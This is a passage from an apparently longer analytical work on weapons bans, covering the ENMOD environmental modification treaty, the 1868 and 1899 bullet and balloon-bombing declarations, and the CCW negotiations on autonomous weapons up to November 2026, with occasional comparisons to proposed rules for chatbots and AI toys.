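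The last seeding flight took place on 5 July 1972. That same month, according to a history of the treaty published by the Federation of American Scientists, the US government renounced the hostile use of climate modification (changing an area's weather over the long term), even if it later became possible. Worldview's *Environmental War* (1975) pointed out that Washington had taken no explicit stand against short-term methods such as cloud seeding, which the United States had been using until that July.

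ENMOD was clearly preemptive for hurricanes and earthquakes, but it came later for rainmaking, which one country had already used in one war. This puts rainmaking in the second of Neil Renic's three stages of regulation, when a weapon is new and in limited use. American officials disagreed, however, about whether a treaty should cover rainmaking.

### The Pentagon's threshold

In July 1973 the Senate passed a resolution asking the government to negotiate a broad ban. The model treaty in the resolution would have prohibited weapons research as well as use. It would have covered any attempt to change rain, hail, lightning, fog, storms, climate or ocean currents, or to trigger earthquakes by releasing strain in rock.

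Howard Taubenfeld, an aerospace law specialist at Southern Methodist University, argued at Pell's hearings that this went too far. A ban on military research would also slow civilian work, he said, because Soviet soldiers fired the rockets that protected crops from hail and American forces had lent planes for drought relief in Texas. He also doubted that making rain was any crueller than dropping bombs. US Army lawyers later defended blinding lasers in much the same way.

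In August 1974, *Memorandum From Michael Guhin of the National Security Council Staff* summarised for Henry Kissinger, the secretary of state, the three policies that the government was considering. The United States could refuse any limits, ban only techniques with "long-term, widespread, or especially severe effects", or ban every hostile use. The defense secretary's office wanted the limited ban. The Joint Chiefs of Staff would have preferred no limits but thought that the limited ban would not seriously harm American forces. The State Department and the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency wanted to ban every hostile use.

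Officials acknowledged among themselves that the threshold would restrict them very little. The State Department's *Minutes of a Senior Review Group Meeting* show Robert Ellsworth, of the Defense Department, telling Kissinger that the United States did not have the technology for most of what the treaty would prohibit. When a colleague said that they could at least create earthquakes, Robert Miller of the arms control agency replied that they couldn't "unless the enemy moves onto the fault first".

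In *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs (Kissinger) to President Ford*, Kissinger warned that critics would accuse the United States of offering to ban everything "except the things we know how to do and have done". He recommended the threshold anyway, mainly because other countries could detect large effects, whereas a little extra rain or fog might look natural. Ford agreed, and the State Department's *National Security Decision Memorandum 277* records the decision.

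The verification argument was reasonable, but it also suited officials who wanted to keep the option of making rain. Kissinger thought the military case for that option was weak. The United States would therefore have lost little under a complete ban, even if other countries could not always tell who was obeying it.

### From two drafts to one

In August 1974, without waiting for talks with Washington, the Soviet Union took the subject to the United Nations. It then proposed a treaty that went well beyond exotic weapons. Jarose, in *A Sleeping Giant?* (2024), a study of the treaty's negotiating records, notes that the Soviet list included flooding land, drying up rivers and burning vegetation, all of which armies had done for centuries. The General Assembly voted 126 to none to send the draft to disarmament negotiators in Geneva, with the United States among the five countries that abstained.

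American officials were unsure what the Soviets wanted. Kissinger guessed that they had needed something to sign at that summer's summit, or that they were behind in the technology and worried about American research. A less likely possibility was that they had discovered something and wanted to stop others from following. Kissinger also said at the meeting that the two-country talks were meant to keep the UN from discussing the issue.

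On 21 August 1975, the American and Soviet delegations presented identical drafts of the treaty in Geneva. Jarose could not establish how they had compromised, but the text seems to have been mostly American. Its threshold came almost word for word from the Pentagon.

Sweden, Argentina, West Germany and Pakistan complained that the examples in the new drafts, such as earthquakes and tsunamis, were too fanciful. Canada had already circulated a paper that included avalanches, fires and diverted rivers among the feasible techniques. Several governments also feared that a list inside the treaty would narrow its meaning, so the negotiators moved the examples to a separate document. They also added a committee of experts and review conferences to the treaty.

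The General Assembly approved the treaty on 10 December 1976 by 96 votes to 8, with 30 abstentions. It came into force on 5 October 1978, when the twentieth country ratified it. The US Senate consented to ratification a year later by 98 votes to none.

### What the treaty prohibits

The United Nations' *Convention on the Prohibition of Military or Any Other Hostile Use* (1976) sets an effect threshold. Article I forbids military or other hostile use of techniques "having widespread, long-lasting or severe effects" as a means of destruction, damage or injury to another member. The negotiators agreed on a meaning for each word:

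- "Widespread" means covering an area on the scale of several hundred square kilometres.
- "Long-lasting" means lasting for months, or about a season.
- "Severe" means seriously or significantly disrupting or harming people's lives, natural or economic resources, or other assets.

The treaty bans hostile environmental modification whose effects are widespread, long-lasting or severe, and any one of the three is enough. A 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions uses similar words but joins them with "and", so damage must meet all three criteria. It must also last for a decade or more.

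These definitions are in a set of "understandings" that the negotiators sent to the General Assembly with the treaty. UNODA's *Convention on the Prohibition of Military or Any Other Hostile Use*, a guide from the UN disarmament office, calls the understandings an integral part of the convention but also says they are not incorporated into it. In practice, governments and scholars rely on them.

Article II defines a technique as a way of changing the Earth or outer space "through the deliberate manipulation of natural processes", so a shell that accidentally starts a forest fire is outside the treaty, however large the fire. ENMOD's ban depends on what an attacker meant to do to the environment and how large the effects were, whereas the laser protocol's ban depends on a weapon's design.

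Only members are protected. Some delegations wanted to protect every country, but most thought that this would leave outsiders with no reason to join.

Article III protects peaceful uses and gives members a right to take part in "the fullest possible exchange" of information about them. The treaty does not restrict research, a condition all the American agencies had insisted on. A government may therefore develop a technique for its farmers and share it, even if this also gives its army a capability restrained only by the ban on hostile use.

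The treaty also does not prohibit a peaceful project that ruins a neighbour's harvest. Taubenfeld warned in 1974 that countries trying to improve their own weather at others' expense could threaten peace more than weather weapons would. The Senate's model treaty did not prohibit such projects either.

### One storm and one season

Suppose two members are at war and one seeds a single cloud over the other's supply road. Soyster told the senators that the effects normally lasted about half an hour. A storm six kilometres across covers less than 30 square kilometres. If the rain only makes the road muddy, the effects are not widespread, long-lasting or severe, so ENMOD permits the attack. But if the rain causes a landslide that hits a village, the effects could be severe, because severity has no minimum area or duration.

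Soyster said that with continuous seeding in ideal conditions, crews could join groups of clouds into one storm about 20 miles (32 kilometres) across, with effects lasting six hours at most. A circle of that width covers about 800 square kilometres, so on a literal reading, one afternoon of heavy rain could be "widespread". The Pentagon had wanted a threshold partly to keep this sort of operation legal, so the final numbers seem stricter than it intended.

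A larger operation would resemble the real one, with flights from March to November across much of southern Laos. The treaty does not settle whether lawyers should treat all the flights as one operation or judge each storm separately. A single operation lasting a season easily passes the threshold, but most of the individual storms probably fall below it. The attacker could also argue that mud is an inconvenience and not "damage", although that would be harder to argue about landslides and washed-out crossings.

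The country under attack would still have to show that cloud seeding had caused the rain. Even the Pentagon, which had the flight records, could not measure its own results precisely, and the attacked country would be able to observe only the weather. A regulator would face a similar problem in proving that a chatbot had made its users lastingly dependent, because people become lonelier or less lonely for many other reasons.

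### The argument over small attacks

Jozef Goldblat, a Polish diplomat and arms control author, criticised the threshold from the start and thought the only good rule was an absolute ban. Goldblat believed that no rational army would cause the disasters listed in the understandings, because it could not confine the effects to the enemy, and that the treaty did not ban more limited techniques.

Joseph Martin, the American delegate, had replied to similar complaints about the list during the negotiations. He explained that the drafters had chosen extreme examples because these would always break the treaty, and that smaller effects could break it too. The Dutch delegate, van der Zee, tried to find hostile acts that the treaty would allow, and found only making or clearing fog, diverting a creek near a border, and "other such small activities".

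The Dutch reply is better than it sounds, because the thresholds in the understandings are quite low and an attack has to exceed only one of them. But it does not address the problem of proof. A photograph of an aircraft seeding clouds over enemy territory might be enough to show a violation of an absolute ban, but when the ban has a threshold, someone also has to measure the effects.

Edith Brown Weiss of the Brookings Institution proposed a simpler alternative, a ban on all hostile uses with a narrow exception, if one was needed, for clearing fog so that aircraft could land on their own or an ally's airfields or ships. Her proposal would have protected the most obvious legitimate military use without requiring anyone to measure rainfall. Governments tried to remove or clarify the threshold during the negotiations and again at the review conferences, but never reached consensus.

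### How a complaint would work

A member that suspects a violation can first consult the other country. It can also ask the UN secretary-general to convene a committee of experts, who must do so within a month. Every member may appoint an expert. The committee can make findings of fact but cannot vote on matters of substance, and its summary must include all the views presented to it, including any claim by the accused country's expert that the weather was responsible.

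The next step is a complaint to the UN Security Council, which may investigate. Members of the treaty must cooperate with an investigation and help a country the Council finds to be a victim. But China, Russia, the United States and Britain all belong to ENMOD and can veto Council decisions, so the procedure is weakest against some of the countries most able to modify the environment.

No member has ever made a formal complaint under ENMOD. The closest case followed the 1991 Gulf War, during which Iraq set fire to oil wells and polluted the sea. Argentina called this a clear case of prohibited environmental modification, but Iraq had not joined the treaty. Still, ENMOD has a complaint procedure, which the laser protocol lacks.

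### Herbicides and the broader reading

The United States had sprayed large areas of Vietnamese jungle with herbicides such as Agent Orange. During the negotiations, the British delegate asked whether ENMOD would prohibit this, and Martin said it would if the effects passed the threshold. That answer became the basis for the treaty's only important clarification. At the second review conference, in 1992, members agreed that the hostile use of herbicides breaks the treaty if it upsets the ecological balance of a region and so causes widespread, long-lasting or severe effects on another member.

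Delegations could not agree on whether the treaty covered other simple methods. Some thought it covered any technology, old or new. According to the Canadian delegate, others called it a futuristic document about weapons not yet invented, but still accepted that it covered herbicides, which already existed.

Jarose, a doctoral researcher at the University of Adelaide, argues that the treaty covers any deliberate method of changing the environment, including fire, poison and explosives. Most commentators think it applies only when an attacker sets off a natural force, such as a tidal wave, which then does the damage. She replies that spraying plants sets off no such force, so the members' decision on herbicides makes the narrow reading hard to defend. She also shows that negotiators discussed burning forests, diverting rivers and introducing invasive species. In explaining the definition,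 Martin distinguished deliberate from incidental damage and did not mention how advanced the method had to be.

On this reading, Russia probably broke the treaty if it deliberately destroyed Ukraine's Kakhovka Dam, flooding a huge area. China may have broken the treaty by building military bases on coral reefs in the South China Sea, if the resulting loss of fish harmed Vietnam.

Jarose is persuasive about herbicides and about the weakness of the usual view. Her wider conclusion is less secure, because the treaty's preamble refers to "new means of warfare", and the 1992 conference discussed low-technology methods but did not agree that the treaty covers all of them. If she is right, ENMOD is much less preemptive than it looks, because many of the acts it prohibits have been part of war since ancient times.

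### The case for joining in 2026

ENMOD has 78 members, compared with 111 for the laser protocol. Only nine countries have joined in the past 20 years, and France still has not. In 2013, the secretary-general asked members whether they wanted a third review conference, and fewer than the required ten said yes.

The International Committee of the Red Cross is now trying to revive interest in the treaty. *ENMOD*, a March 2026 article by its legal advisers Murphy and Obregón Gieseken, urges more countries to join. Nigeria and the European Union's member states had pledged in 2024 to consider doing so. The advisers argue that technology has caught up with what negotiators imagined in the 1970s, and that climate change may tempt armies to use it. They add that damaged ecosystems now recover less easily, and that satellites and other new tools make it easier to document harm.

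The most practical argument for joining is that a country has to join to be protected. This is a good reason, because a country that joins gives up little and gains a legal claim against four of the five permanent members of the Security Council. The claim about technology is weaker, because much of the evidence for it concerns geoengineering (large-scale attempts to counteract global warming), and ENMOD would not restrict a peaceful geoengineering project even if it harmed other countries. Better monitoring is more promising, because it could help with the problem of proof, at least for floods and dead forests, though it would help less with rain.

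The ICRC also seems to have moved slightly towards Jarose's view. Its 2003 factsheet gave hurricanes, tidal waves and changes in climate as examples of what ENMOD was meant to prevent. The May 2026 version, *1976 Convention on the Prohibition of Military or Any Hostile Use*, adds changes in weather patterns and upsets to a region's ecological balance.

### Restraint, or nothing to restrain

States never developed artificial earthquakes or steered hurricanes as weapons. This may be because the ban worked, or because nobody could have built a useful weapon of this kind anyway.

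The second explanation has better evidence. In a 1974 study, the Department of Defense told the White House that no one could alter the oceans, the ground or the upper atmosphere in a controlled, militarily useful way. It described the state of the art as "minimal" even for modifying fog and rain, where techniques were most advanced. It expected climate modification to have limited military use because the results would be unpredictable and hard to hide. The Pentagon had some reason to play down a controversial programme, but it also asked for more research in case of technological surprise, so it was not trying to dismiss the whole subject.

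The treaty cannot explain why the United States stopped using rainmaking as a weapon, which would otherwise be the best test of the treaty's effect because rainmaking had actually been used in war. The United States stopped more than four years before the General Assembly approved the treaty, and it then negotiated a threshold meant to keep rainmaking legal. If anything restrained the Pentagon, it was exposure and the end of the war.

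The ban may still have had some influence. Australia's guide to the legal review of new weapons includes a check for compliance with ENMOD, and Uruguay and Senegal have made violations a crime. Rules like these could stop a project before outsiders hear of it, although there is no known example.

Jarose's reading makes the record look worse. If the treaty covers dams and reefs, members may have broken it in recent years without facing a formal complaint. If it covers only exotic weapons, they have had almost nothing to give up. There is no known case of a country that had a weapon clearly covered by the ban, had a reason to use it against another member, and decided not to. Such a case would be much stronger evidence of restraint.

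## Explosive bullets in 1868 and bombs dropped from balloons in 1899

Two older bans are easier to judge than ENMOD. In 1868 a group of mostly European governments agreed not to use exploding rifle bullets, and armies still review new ammunition against a principle first written down in that ban. In 1899 many of the same governments agreed not to drop explosives from balloons for five years. Six years after that ban expired, Italy dropped bombs from an aeroplane.

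### A bullet for blowing up wagons

In 1863 Russian engineers developed a rifle bullet that exploded when it hit something hard, so that a marksman could blow up an ammunition wagon. Hunters had shot big game with exploding bullets since the 1820s. The military bullet was a hollow shell filled with explosive, and it fitted ordinary rifles, so an army could adopt it without buying new guns. Prussia, Austria, Switzerland and Bavaria soon had their own versions. By 1867 engineers had modified the bullet to explode in soft targets too, such as a man or a horse.

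Russia at first issued only ten explosive bullets to each soldier and allowed their use only against wagons, but officials doubted that soldiers would follow this restriction in the middle of a battle. In May 1868 Tsar Alexander II asked other governments to agree on a rule for the bullets.

Russia is usually said to have thought the modified bullet inhuman, and to have wanted neither to use it nor to let another country benefit from it. This account appears in *St Petersburg Declaration relating to Explosive Projectiles, 1868*, a page on the Swedish legal database lagen.nu. Watts (2015), in *Regulation-Tolerant Weapons, Regulation-Resistant Weapons and the Law of War*, mentions a less flattering theory, that Russia feared an arms race it could not afford. This is plausible, but the document Watts cites is weak evidence because it is a Russian complaint about military spending from 1898,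 thirty years after the declaration.

### The 400-gram line

Russia initially hoped to keep the exploding bullet for use against wagons. A treaty could have banned only bullets sensitive enough to explode in flesh, or armies could have given the bullets to selected troops with orders to shoot at equipment. Neither idea was realistic, and the delegates who met in St Petersburg that autumn banned all exploding bullets. They gave up a legitimate use to get a simple rule. The laser negotiators later refused to give up rangefinders in the same way, but the 1868 delegates lost less by their choice because artillery could also destroy a wagon.

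Artillery shells explode by design, so the delegates had to exempt them. The *Declaration Renouncing the Use, in Time of War, of Explosive Projectiles*, available from the ICRC, covers only projectiles under 400 grams that are "either explosive or charged with fulminating or inflammable substances". Rifle bullets of the period weighed a few tens of grams, so there were few borderline cases, and anyone could apply the rule by weighing the projectile. This is a physical specification, which none of the four kinds of definition used in the chatbot debate quite matches. It works when the harmful feature comes with something measurable, such as weight, but a chatbot's affection has no comparable property.

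Britain disliked the idea of limiting military technology. It had a small army and a rich, inventive industry, so officials thought such limits would hurt Britain more than its rivals. When Prussia tried to widen the talks to other weapons, Britain agreed to discuss only explosive bullets.

The 1868 ban covers one kind of projectile, but its preamble states a general principle that the only legitimate aim in war is to weaken the enemy's forces, and that weapons that "uselessly aggravate the sufferings of disabled men" exceed that aim.

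Nineteen states joined the ban on exploding bullets. They promised to obey it only in wars among themselves, and it would cease to apply if a non-member entered the war. Armies have reason to want such a clause, since it frees them from a restriction that the enemy ignores. But the clause also left Britain, which had insisted on it, free to fire exploding bullets in colonial wars. That most of humanity was left unprotected suggests that the governments did not find the wounds intolerable in principle.

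### The dum-dum bullet

By the 1890s European armies had changed from large lead bullets to narrow, fast ones with a hard metal jacket. Some people called these bullets "humanitarian" because they left smaller, cleaner wounds (Abbenhuis 2026, *Bullets That Do Not Kill*). British soldiers on India's north-west frontier complained that men they had shot kept charging. The ammunition factory at Dum Dum, near Calcutta, responded with a bullet whose soft lead core was exposed at the tip. The lead spread on impact and tore a much larger wound.

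The 1868 declaration did not ban this bullet, which weighed far less than 400 grams but contained no explosive and nothing that would burn. The British government made essentially this argument when critics questioned the bullet's legality in Parliament in 1898. It had more trouble answering the charge that Britain was ignoring the spirit of the declaration, since the preamble condemned useless suffering however a bullet caused it.

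Britain designed the bullet to stop men who were charging, and the ban happened not to cover it. Britain does not seem to have been trying to evade the law.

Expanding bullets were not new either. Finabel (2026), an organisation for cooperation between European armies, points out that the soft lead bullets of earlier decades had also deformed on impact. By then, however, people could compare expanding bullets with the milder jacketed bullet.

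At the 1899 peace conference in The Hague, the Swiss and Dutch delegations asked for a ban on expanding bullets. Sir John Ardagh, for Britain, argued that a "civilized" soldier stops fighting once he is shot, whereas a "savage" keeps coming. A Russian delegate answered that this distinction was contrary to the humanitarian spirit of the age. Only Britain and the United States opposed the ban, warning that armies would go back to larger bullets.

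The declaration prohibits bullets that "expand or flatten easily in the human body", with exposed cores and cut jackets as examples. Because the main test is what the bullet does in the body, a manufacturer cannot avoid the ban by finding a new way to make a bullet expand.

*Humanitarian bullets and man-killers*, by Abbenhuis, Bogdan and Wordsworth, attributes the ban largely to a media spectacle about the wounds the bullets caused. Most of the governments that voted for the ban also gave up little, since few armies other than Britain's used the bullets in combat.

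Ardagh's argument about colonial wars was flawed because the new declaration also applied only between its members. Britain could have signed it and kept using the bullets in India and Sudan. Its refusal suggests that it wanted to keep them for a European war as well. Britain joined in 1907.

### What is left of the two bullet bans

The ban on expanding bullets has held up better than the one on exploding bullets. Watts judges that states have mostly obeyed it. The United States never joined but has said it would apply the rule in international wars, and the statute of the International Criminal Court makes using expanding bullets a war crime. There are probably exceptions, such as in a hostage rescue, where a bullet that stops inside its target is safer for people nearby.

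Many armies, however, have exploding rounds well under 400 grams, which they use against lightly armoured vehicles. They argue that these rounds are lawful because they are designed for use against equipment. This argument in effect replaces the weight limit with a test of purpose. The ICRC holds that using exploding bullets against people is illegal for all states, whether or not they joined the declaration. The United States rejects a rule that broad and seems to accept only a ban on projectiles designed to explode inside the body.

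*The XM25 Individual Semi-Automatic Airburst Weapon System and International Law* (Fry, 2013) argued for enforcing something closer to the original limit. The XM25 was an American shoulder-fired weapon whose 25-millimetre rounds exploded at a set distance, so that soldiers could hit people hiding behind walls. Fry argued that it was illegal, partly because of the projectile's weight. The US Army had already sent five to Afghanistan in 2010.

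Watts reports that many people now regard the 1868 ban as obsolete, and its weight threshold probably is. The rule against making bullets explode inside a person has more support and is closer to what first worried the Tsar's officials.

### Five years without bombs from balloons

Balloons had a poor record as weapons. The Lieber Institute's *Modern Attack Balloons and the 1907 Hague Balloons Declaration* (2026), by the American military lawyer Ted Richard, describes how Austria sent unmanned balloons carrying explosives over Venice in 1849. Some blew back and exploded above the Austrian troops.

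Russia put balloons on the agenda for the 1899 conference. William Crozier, a captain in the American delegation, argued that bombs dropped from balloons were so inaccurate that they might hit people unconnected with the fighting, without helping the army that dropped them. But he expected the technology to improve, and he proposed limiting the ban to five years. A ban based on inaccuracy would no longer be justified once airships could bomb accurately.

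The ICRC's text of *Declaration (IV,1), to Prohibit, for the Term of Five Years, the Launching* covers projectiles and explosives launched "from balloons, or by other new methods of a similar nature". This was good drafting, because the words seem broad enough to include aeroplanes, even though the Wright brothers did not fly until 1903.

The ban took effect on 4 September 1900 and ended on 4 September 1905. China ratified it less than ten months before it ended, according to the Dutch government's list of members, Overheid.nl's *Declaration concerning the prohibition of the discharge of projectiles and explosives*. Britain is not on the list. Lord Wolseley, one of Britain's most senior soldiers, had recommended looking into bombing from balloons because superior weapons could make up for a small army.

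### How aviation changed the vote

At the second Hague conference in 1907, Belgium proposed renewing the ban. By then several countries had steerable airships, and their governments' positions on the ban had changed as their own airships progressed.

| Country | The 1899 ban | Military aviation by 1907 | Position in 1907 |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | Ratified | The leading air power | Voted against renewal |
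| Russia | Proposed the topic and ratified | Growing quickly | Voted against renewal |
| Germany | Ratified | A large airship fleet | Would accept renewal only if everyone did |
| Italy | Ratified | Advancing | Wanted to allow steerable airships with military crews |
| Britain | Stayed out | Negligible | Supported renewal |

Britain changed its position in eight years because it relied on its navy for protection and worried that aircraft could make the navy matter less, not because it had become more humane. Its delegate, Lord Reay, told the conference that land and sea were enough for military operations, according to *Hague Peace Convention*, a newspaper report held by the National Library of New Zealand. Thirty countries supported the Belgian proposal, five opposed it and nine abstained.

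Italy proposed banning drifting balloons, which nobody could aim, while allowing airships that a crew could steer. This addressed Crozier's objection. The committee passed the proposal by 21 votes to 8, with 14 abstentions, but it did not become part of the final declaration.

Delegates instead renewed the 1899 ban until the end of a third peace conference. Of the great powers, only Britain and the United States ratified it. The countries with air forces preferred to change the rules of land warfare, which already prohibited bombarding undefended towns. The new wording prohibited it "by any means whatsoever". This put bombs under the same rule as artillery shells, but it left defended towns open to attack, and an attacker could describe almost any city with soldiers in it as defended.

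The First World War prevented the third conference from meeting, so the 1907 declaration has never expired. lagen.nu's *Hague Declaration (IV,1) prohibiting Projectiles from Balloons, 1899* describes it as formally in force. In May 1942 the US War Department announced that the declaration "is not binding and will not be observed", but the United States never formally withdrew.

The question has become slightly more practical since Ukraine began sending balloons with bombs and attack drones into Russia. Neither country is bound by the ban, but the United States and China both joined it. Richard recommends that the United States withdraw properly before it wants such weapons.

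### From Libya to the draft rules of 1923

In November 1911, while fighting the Ottoman Empire in Libya, Italy carried out the first successful bombing from an aeroplane. Italy had joined the 1899 ban, which had since expired, but had refused to sign the 1907 ban. By the end of the First World War, all the major belligerents had bombed enemy cities.

A commission of lawyers then drafted the 1923 Hague Rules of Air Warfare, which would have banned bombing meant to terrorise civilians, destroy non-military private property or injure non-combatants. No government adopted them as binding law. In the early 1930s the United States proposed abolishing bombers, and some governments raised the dual-use objection that civil aircraft could also drop bombs.

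Balloons proved as inaccurate as Crozier had said. During the Second World War, Britain floated thousands of them towards Germany, some carrying fire bombs and others trailing wires to short-circuit power lines. They did real damage there, but one knocked out the electricity in Ipswich, in England, and another caused a train collision in neutral Sweden. Japan launched about 9,000 balloon bombs at North America. Only one caused any deaths, killing a pregnant woman and five Sunday school students on an outing in Oregon. By then, aeroplanes had long been the main means of bombing from the air.

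### Why the bullet ban lasted longer

Violations of both bans could be detected, so the ability to check compliance does not explain the difference between them. Surgeons could examine wounds and armies could inspect captured cartridges, and residents of a bombed town would know about the attack.

The quality of the definitions does not explain the two bans' different outcomes either. The 1868 text was more precise, but it left out the dum-dum bullet and included anti-vehicle rounds that armies later wanted. The balloon ban failed even though its text also covered new kinds of machines.

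The weapons' usefulness is a better explanation. An ordinary bullet already disables most of the people it hits, so an army gains little from one that explodes. Bombing from the air let armies attack places they could not otherwise reach. In 1899 this advantage was mostly hypothetical, so the ban was easy to sign, but by 1907 the leading air powers expected to benefit from bombing.

The expiry date made it easy for them to leave. In 1907 France only had to decline to renew the declaration, rather than break or denounce a treaty. But a permanent ban would probably not have saved any cities from bombing. The 1899 declaration, like the bullet bans, ceased to apply once a non-member joined a war. If Britain had still been outside it in 1914, the ban would have ceased to apply to all sides on 4 August, when Britain entered the First World War.

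The 1868 declaration had the same weakness, since the United States never joined it but fought in both world wars. Even so, Watts cites a history that found the early use of exploding and expanding bullets "surprisingly controlled". Armies seem to have held back less because of the legal obligation than because they lost little by doing so.

A time limit is still a reasonable way to get agreement when nobody knows how a technology will develop. The delegates' mistake in 1899 was to set a deadline in years when their objection was to inaccuracy, and the 1907 version was to last until the end of a diplomatic meeting that never happened. A ban that ended when airships passed an accuracy test would have matched their reasons better, although governments would have argued about the test. The same problem applies to the temporary bans on AI toys that some legislators have proposed. If lawmakers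 do not say what evidence would justify ending or extending a ban, the decision may depend on how many toys companies expect to sell by then.

### Whether the failed ban was worth having

Some scholars of the laws of war argue that later laws built even on the balloon ban, because it brought bombing under legal discussion. When French aircraft attacked German factories in 1915, France felt it had to explain that the factories made poison gas. The League of Nations cited the 1923 rules when it condemned the bombing of Spanish and Chinese cities in the 1930s, and a Tokyo court relied on them in 1963 when it judged the atomic bombings. In 1977 states finally agreed on detailed rules for air attacks on land targets.

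But the 1977 agreement came 66 years after the first aeroplane bombing, and Guernica, Hiroshima and Nagasaki were bombed in the meantime. It is also hard to show that the balloon declaration led to the agreement, because governments had other reasons to protect civilians from bombing after the Second World War.

The argument is much stronger for bullets. Critics used the preamble to the 1868 St Petersburg Declaration against the dum-dum within a few years of its invention, and governments banned the bullet soon afterwards. All three of the 1899 weapons declarations, including the one on balloons, refer to the St Petersburg Declaration. An early ban with too narrow a definition can still help later lawmakers if it explains what the drafters objected to, though this did little for people who were bombed from the air in the meantime.

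## The attempt since 2013 to ban autonomous weapons

An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without a person approving each attack. Governments have discussed rules for these weapons since 2013 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), the treaty to which states added the ban on blinding lasers. They have not agreed on any binding rules. In November 2026 they gave an expert group two more years to draft a text and postponed deciding whether the text would be legally binding.

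### Which weapons are autonomous

Suppose an army has a drone with a camera, a small computer and an explosive charge, and can use it in three ways. If a pilot steers the drone into a tank, it is an ordinary remote-controlled weapon. If the pilot marks the tank on a screen and lets software steer the last few hundred metres, a person has still picked the target. If the pilot sends the drone to search a valley for anything that looks like a tank, the software picks the target, and the weapon would be autonomous under most definitions.

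For years states could not agree on which weapons a ban should cover. A broad definition includes weapons that navies have used for decades, such as guns that shoot down incoming missiles faster than a sailor could react, while a narrow one covers almost nothing. In a 2018 position paper, China listed five characteristics of the weapons it had in mind, including that nobody could stop the weapon once it had started and that it could learn to do things its users did not expect. Few commanders would want such a weapon, so they would give up little if it were banned.

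*Rolling text* (2025), the expert group's December draft, describes a system that can "identify, select, and engage a target, without intervention by a human operator". A system still fits this description if an operator has set the target's parameters in advance, so the draft would cover the drone searching the valley.

By September 2026 the wording referred to what a system "is capable of" doing. According to an automatic UN transcript, the group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, explained that the definition did not depend on a weapon's designed purpose or primary function, and that the group had considered such proposals but not adopted them. This capability test is the opposite of the laser protocol's purpose test. A manufacturer cannot escape the definition by calling its software a pilot's aid, but the definition also covers a drone whose autonomous mode the army never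 switches on.

The chair also distinguished between a specific group of targets and a class of targets. If officers pick out a particular enemy formation, they have chosen the targets themselves, but if they name a category and the software determines which objects belong to it, the weapon is autonomous. The distinction is sensible, although a formation can scatter and other vehicles can enter it.

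In an August working paper, the ICRC (2026) urged governments not to weaken the definition or narrow its scope. Governments later reached consensus on a definition, but only as a "working characterization" that they may still change. The American delegation called this a significant advance. Türkiye stated for the record that it considered the paragraph containing it merely descriptive.

### The draft rules

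Human Rights Watch called for a preemptive ban on autonomous weapons in November 2012, and a coalition called the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots formed the following spring. In November 2013 the members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) agreed to hold informal meetings on the subject. A formal expert group began work in 2017 and agreed on 11 non-binding guiding principles in 2019. In 2023 the members asked the group to produce "elements of an instrument" by the end of 2026, without saying whether the instrument would be a treaty. The group then met for ten days a year.

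Its December 2025 draft would have prohibited only some uses of autonomous weapons, most of which existing law already forbids. It prohibited using weapons that are inherently indiscriminate, that cause unnecessary suffering, or that an army cannot use lawfully for some other reason. It also prohibited using a weapon if its effects could not be anticipated and limited as the law requires.

The more original part was about human control. States "should" limit which types of target a system may attack on its own, as well as where, for how long and how many times it may attack. They should prevent it from significantly changing its own mission, including by learning during the operation, and should be able to switch it off in time. A commander who followed this advice could still send drones to find and attack tanks in a valley for an hour without approving each strike.

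In *UK stays mute as France, Germany and 40 more states agree*, Article 36, a British group that campaigns on weapons, regretted that an earlier version of the draft contained no ban on autonomous weapons that target people. But it welcomed a joint statement in September 2025 in which 42 states called the draft ready for negotiation. It also predicted that Russia, the United States or another country would probably veto the next step.

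The UN General Assembly, where no country has a veto, was more supportive. In December 2023 it adopted its first resolution on autonomous weapons by 152 votes to 4, with 11 abstentions, and a year later a second by 166 to 3, with 15 abstentions. These resolutions asked for reports and consultations, so a government could support them without giving up any weapons. The United States voted for both, then joined Russia in opposing another in 2025.

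### September and November 2026

The expert group finished its report in the early hours of 5 September 2026. According to IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026), which summarises a Washington Post investigation, American and Russian diplomats spent nearly 15 hours revising the text on the last day. The UN had turned off its cameras, and civil society observers had to leave. The American and Russian delegations each had about ten legal experts, nearly double the number in many other delegations.

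They removed a provision that people should review targets identified by AI before an attack, and a requirement that autonomous weapons be predictable and reliable. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) lists other losses, including references to the weapons' design and development, to ethics, and to explainability and traceability, which help investigators work out why a system attacked something and who was responsible. The report still affirmed that compliance with the law requires human control and judgement.

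Both sides saw merit in the result. Human Rights Watch thought the text was still good enough to start negotiations, which 76 states now supported. Seventy of those states belonged to the CCW, a majority of its 128 members. Austria complained about last-minute changes by "a few delegations" but wanted to use the remaining text. The United States praised the group's work and asked for more time, more meetings and exchanges of national practice.

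The members met in Geneva in November for the CCW's Seventh Review Conference. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push for a binding protocol. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that campaigners counted 98 states that supported such an instrument or were open to negotiating one.

*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the proposal changed over the week. It began as a mandate to negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028. By Friday afternoon it was a "framework protocol", a term nobody seemed able to explain, and during the night it became "an instrument containing binding and non-binding elements". Under the text at about two in the morning, states would still "negotiate" an instrument that included "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia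 reportedly objected to all of these words, and its head of delegation was said to have no instructions from Moscow allowing any negotiations. By half past three, "negotiate" had become "elaborate", and the prohibitions and restrictions had disappeared.

The expert group will work through 2027 and 2028 and then recommend either a binding protocol or a non-binding framework. The Swiss ambassador who presided called this a "significant step forward". The ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate. The ICRC's assessment seems more accurate, because the 2023 mandate also called for the contents of an instrument without settling its legal status. The new mandate does at least call for an instrument and not just its "elements".

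### Consensus and the states that objected

The CCW makes decisions by consensus, so in practice any member can block a proposal by objecting, even one supported by 70 or 98 members. The rule also affects what the majority asks for, because supporters of a treaty spend the final night of negotiations deleting their own proposals, hoping the last objector will accept what remains.

Some governments object to a ban. Le Poidevin (2026) reported in *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome* that the United States preferred something like guidelines because it thought the existing laws of war already governed these weapons. Russia, India and Türkiye took a similar view. A senior diplomat said the American position had hardened over the previous six months, and at least six countries had received formal requests from the United States to support it.

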